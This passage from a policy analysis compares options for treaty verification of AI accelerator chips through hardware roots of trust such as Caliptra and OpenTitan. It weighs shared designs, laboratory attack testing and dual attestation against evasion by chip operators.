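A treaty body could combine the two models by requiring shared RTL and having independent auditors check every integration. The auditors would examine the netlist, bus permissions and fuse settings, and attack finished chips with glitches and power measurements. This would still save inspection work and would reduce the differences between chips that evaders could exploit. Caliptra's trademark audit and the S.A.F.E. reviews already provide much of the process this would need, though chipmakers can currently meet most of the audit's requirements with only a declaration.

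Even perfect integration audits would not protect against a mistake in the shared ROM, which could put the security of a million chips in doubt. The treaty body could spend part of the savings on a longer review of each ROM before any maker sends it to a factory. With a one-year waiting period, reviewers might have found CVE-2026-11835, but the wait would also delay new chips in an industry that introduces a new generation almost every year.

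Another option is to let makers keep their own designs under a common specification but require attack testing of every design. Laboratories chosen by the treaty body would try timing, glitching and power attacks on chips bought from ordinary suppliers, and repeat the tests as new methods appeared. Chinese makers could accept this option more easily than the others, and the tests would measure resistance to attack, which the TPM specification does not set.

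The main reason to doubt laboratory testing is that security laboratories missed both EUCLEAK and the timing leak in ST's TPM. A laboratory can show that particular attacks failed in the time available, but an operator may have more time and may invent a new attack. The treaty body would also have to choose, as with security certificates, between waiting for firmware updates to be tested and accepting untested ones.

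A third option is to approve two open designs, such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, let makers choose either, and require both to use the same attestation format. If each design had an independent 20% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both had one would be 4%, compared with 20% for a single shared design. But the chance that at least one had a serious flaw would rise from 20% to 36%, which would help an evader who could choose any chip.

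A common format would be comparatively easy because both projects use DICE, but the products are less alike. MacDonald and colleagues describe OpenTitan's Earl Grey as a separate microcontroller, already used in Chromebooks, whereas Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip. An accelerator maker would need a version of OpenTitan made for integration, along with new integration rules and audits.

Caliptra and OpenTitan are also not fully independent. Google helped start both, and Caliptra's RTL includes circuits from OpenTitan, including parts of its random number generator and its AES engine. A flaw in one of those circuits could affect both designs. Their main processors and firmware differ, and OpenTitan's ROM is written in C while Caliptra's is in Rust, so they probably would not share most programming errors. A treaty body that wanted the full benefit of having two designs would have to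 identify the common circuits and replace them in one of the designs.

Two designs could also protect the same machine. Many servers have a separate security chip on the motherboard that checks the firmware of other components before letting them start. OpenPRoT, the open firmware project that MacDonald and colleagues also scanned, is for chips of this kind. If the motherboard chip and the accelerator each signed a report, and the verifier required the two to agree, an evader would have to defeat both instead of choosing the weaker one. Inspectors would then have a second component to inspect. The operator also controls the motherboard, and might replace the chip, or show it approved firmware and load something else afterwards. The second report would therefore add little unless inspectors could also confirm how the two chips were connected.
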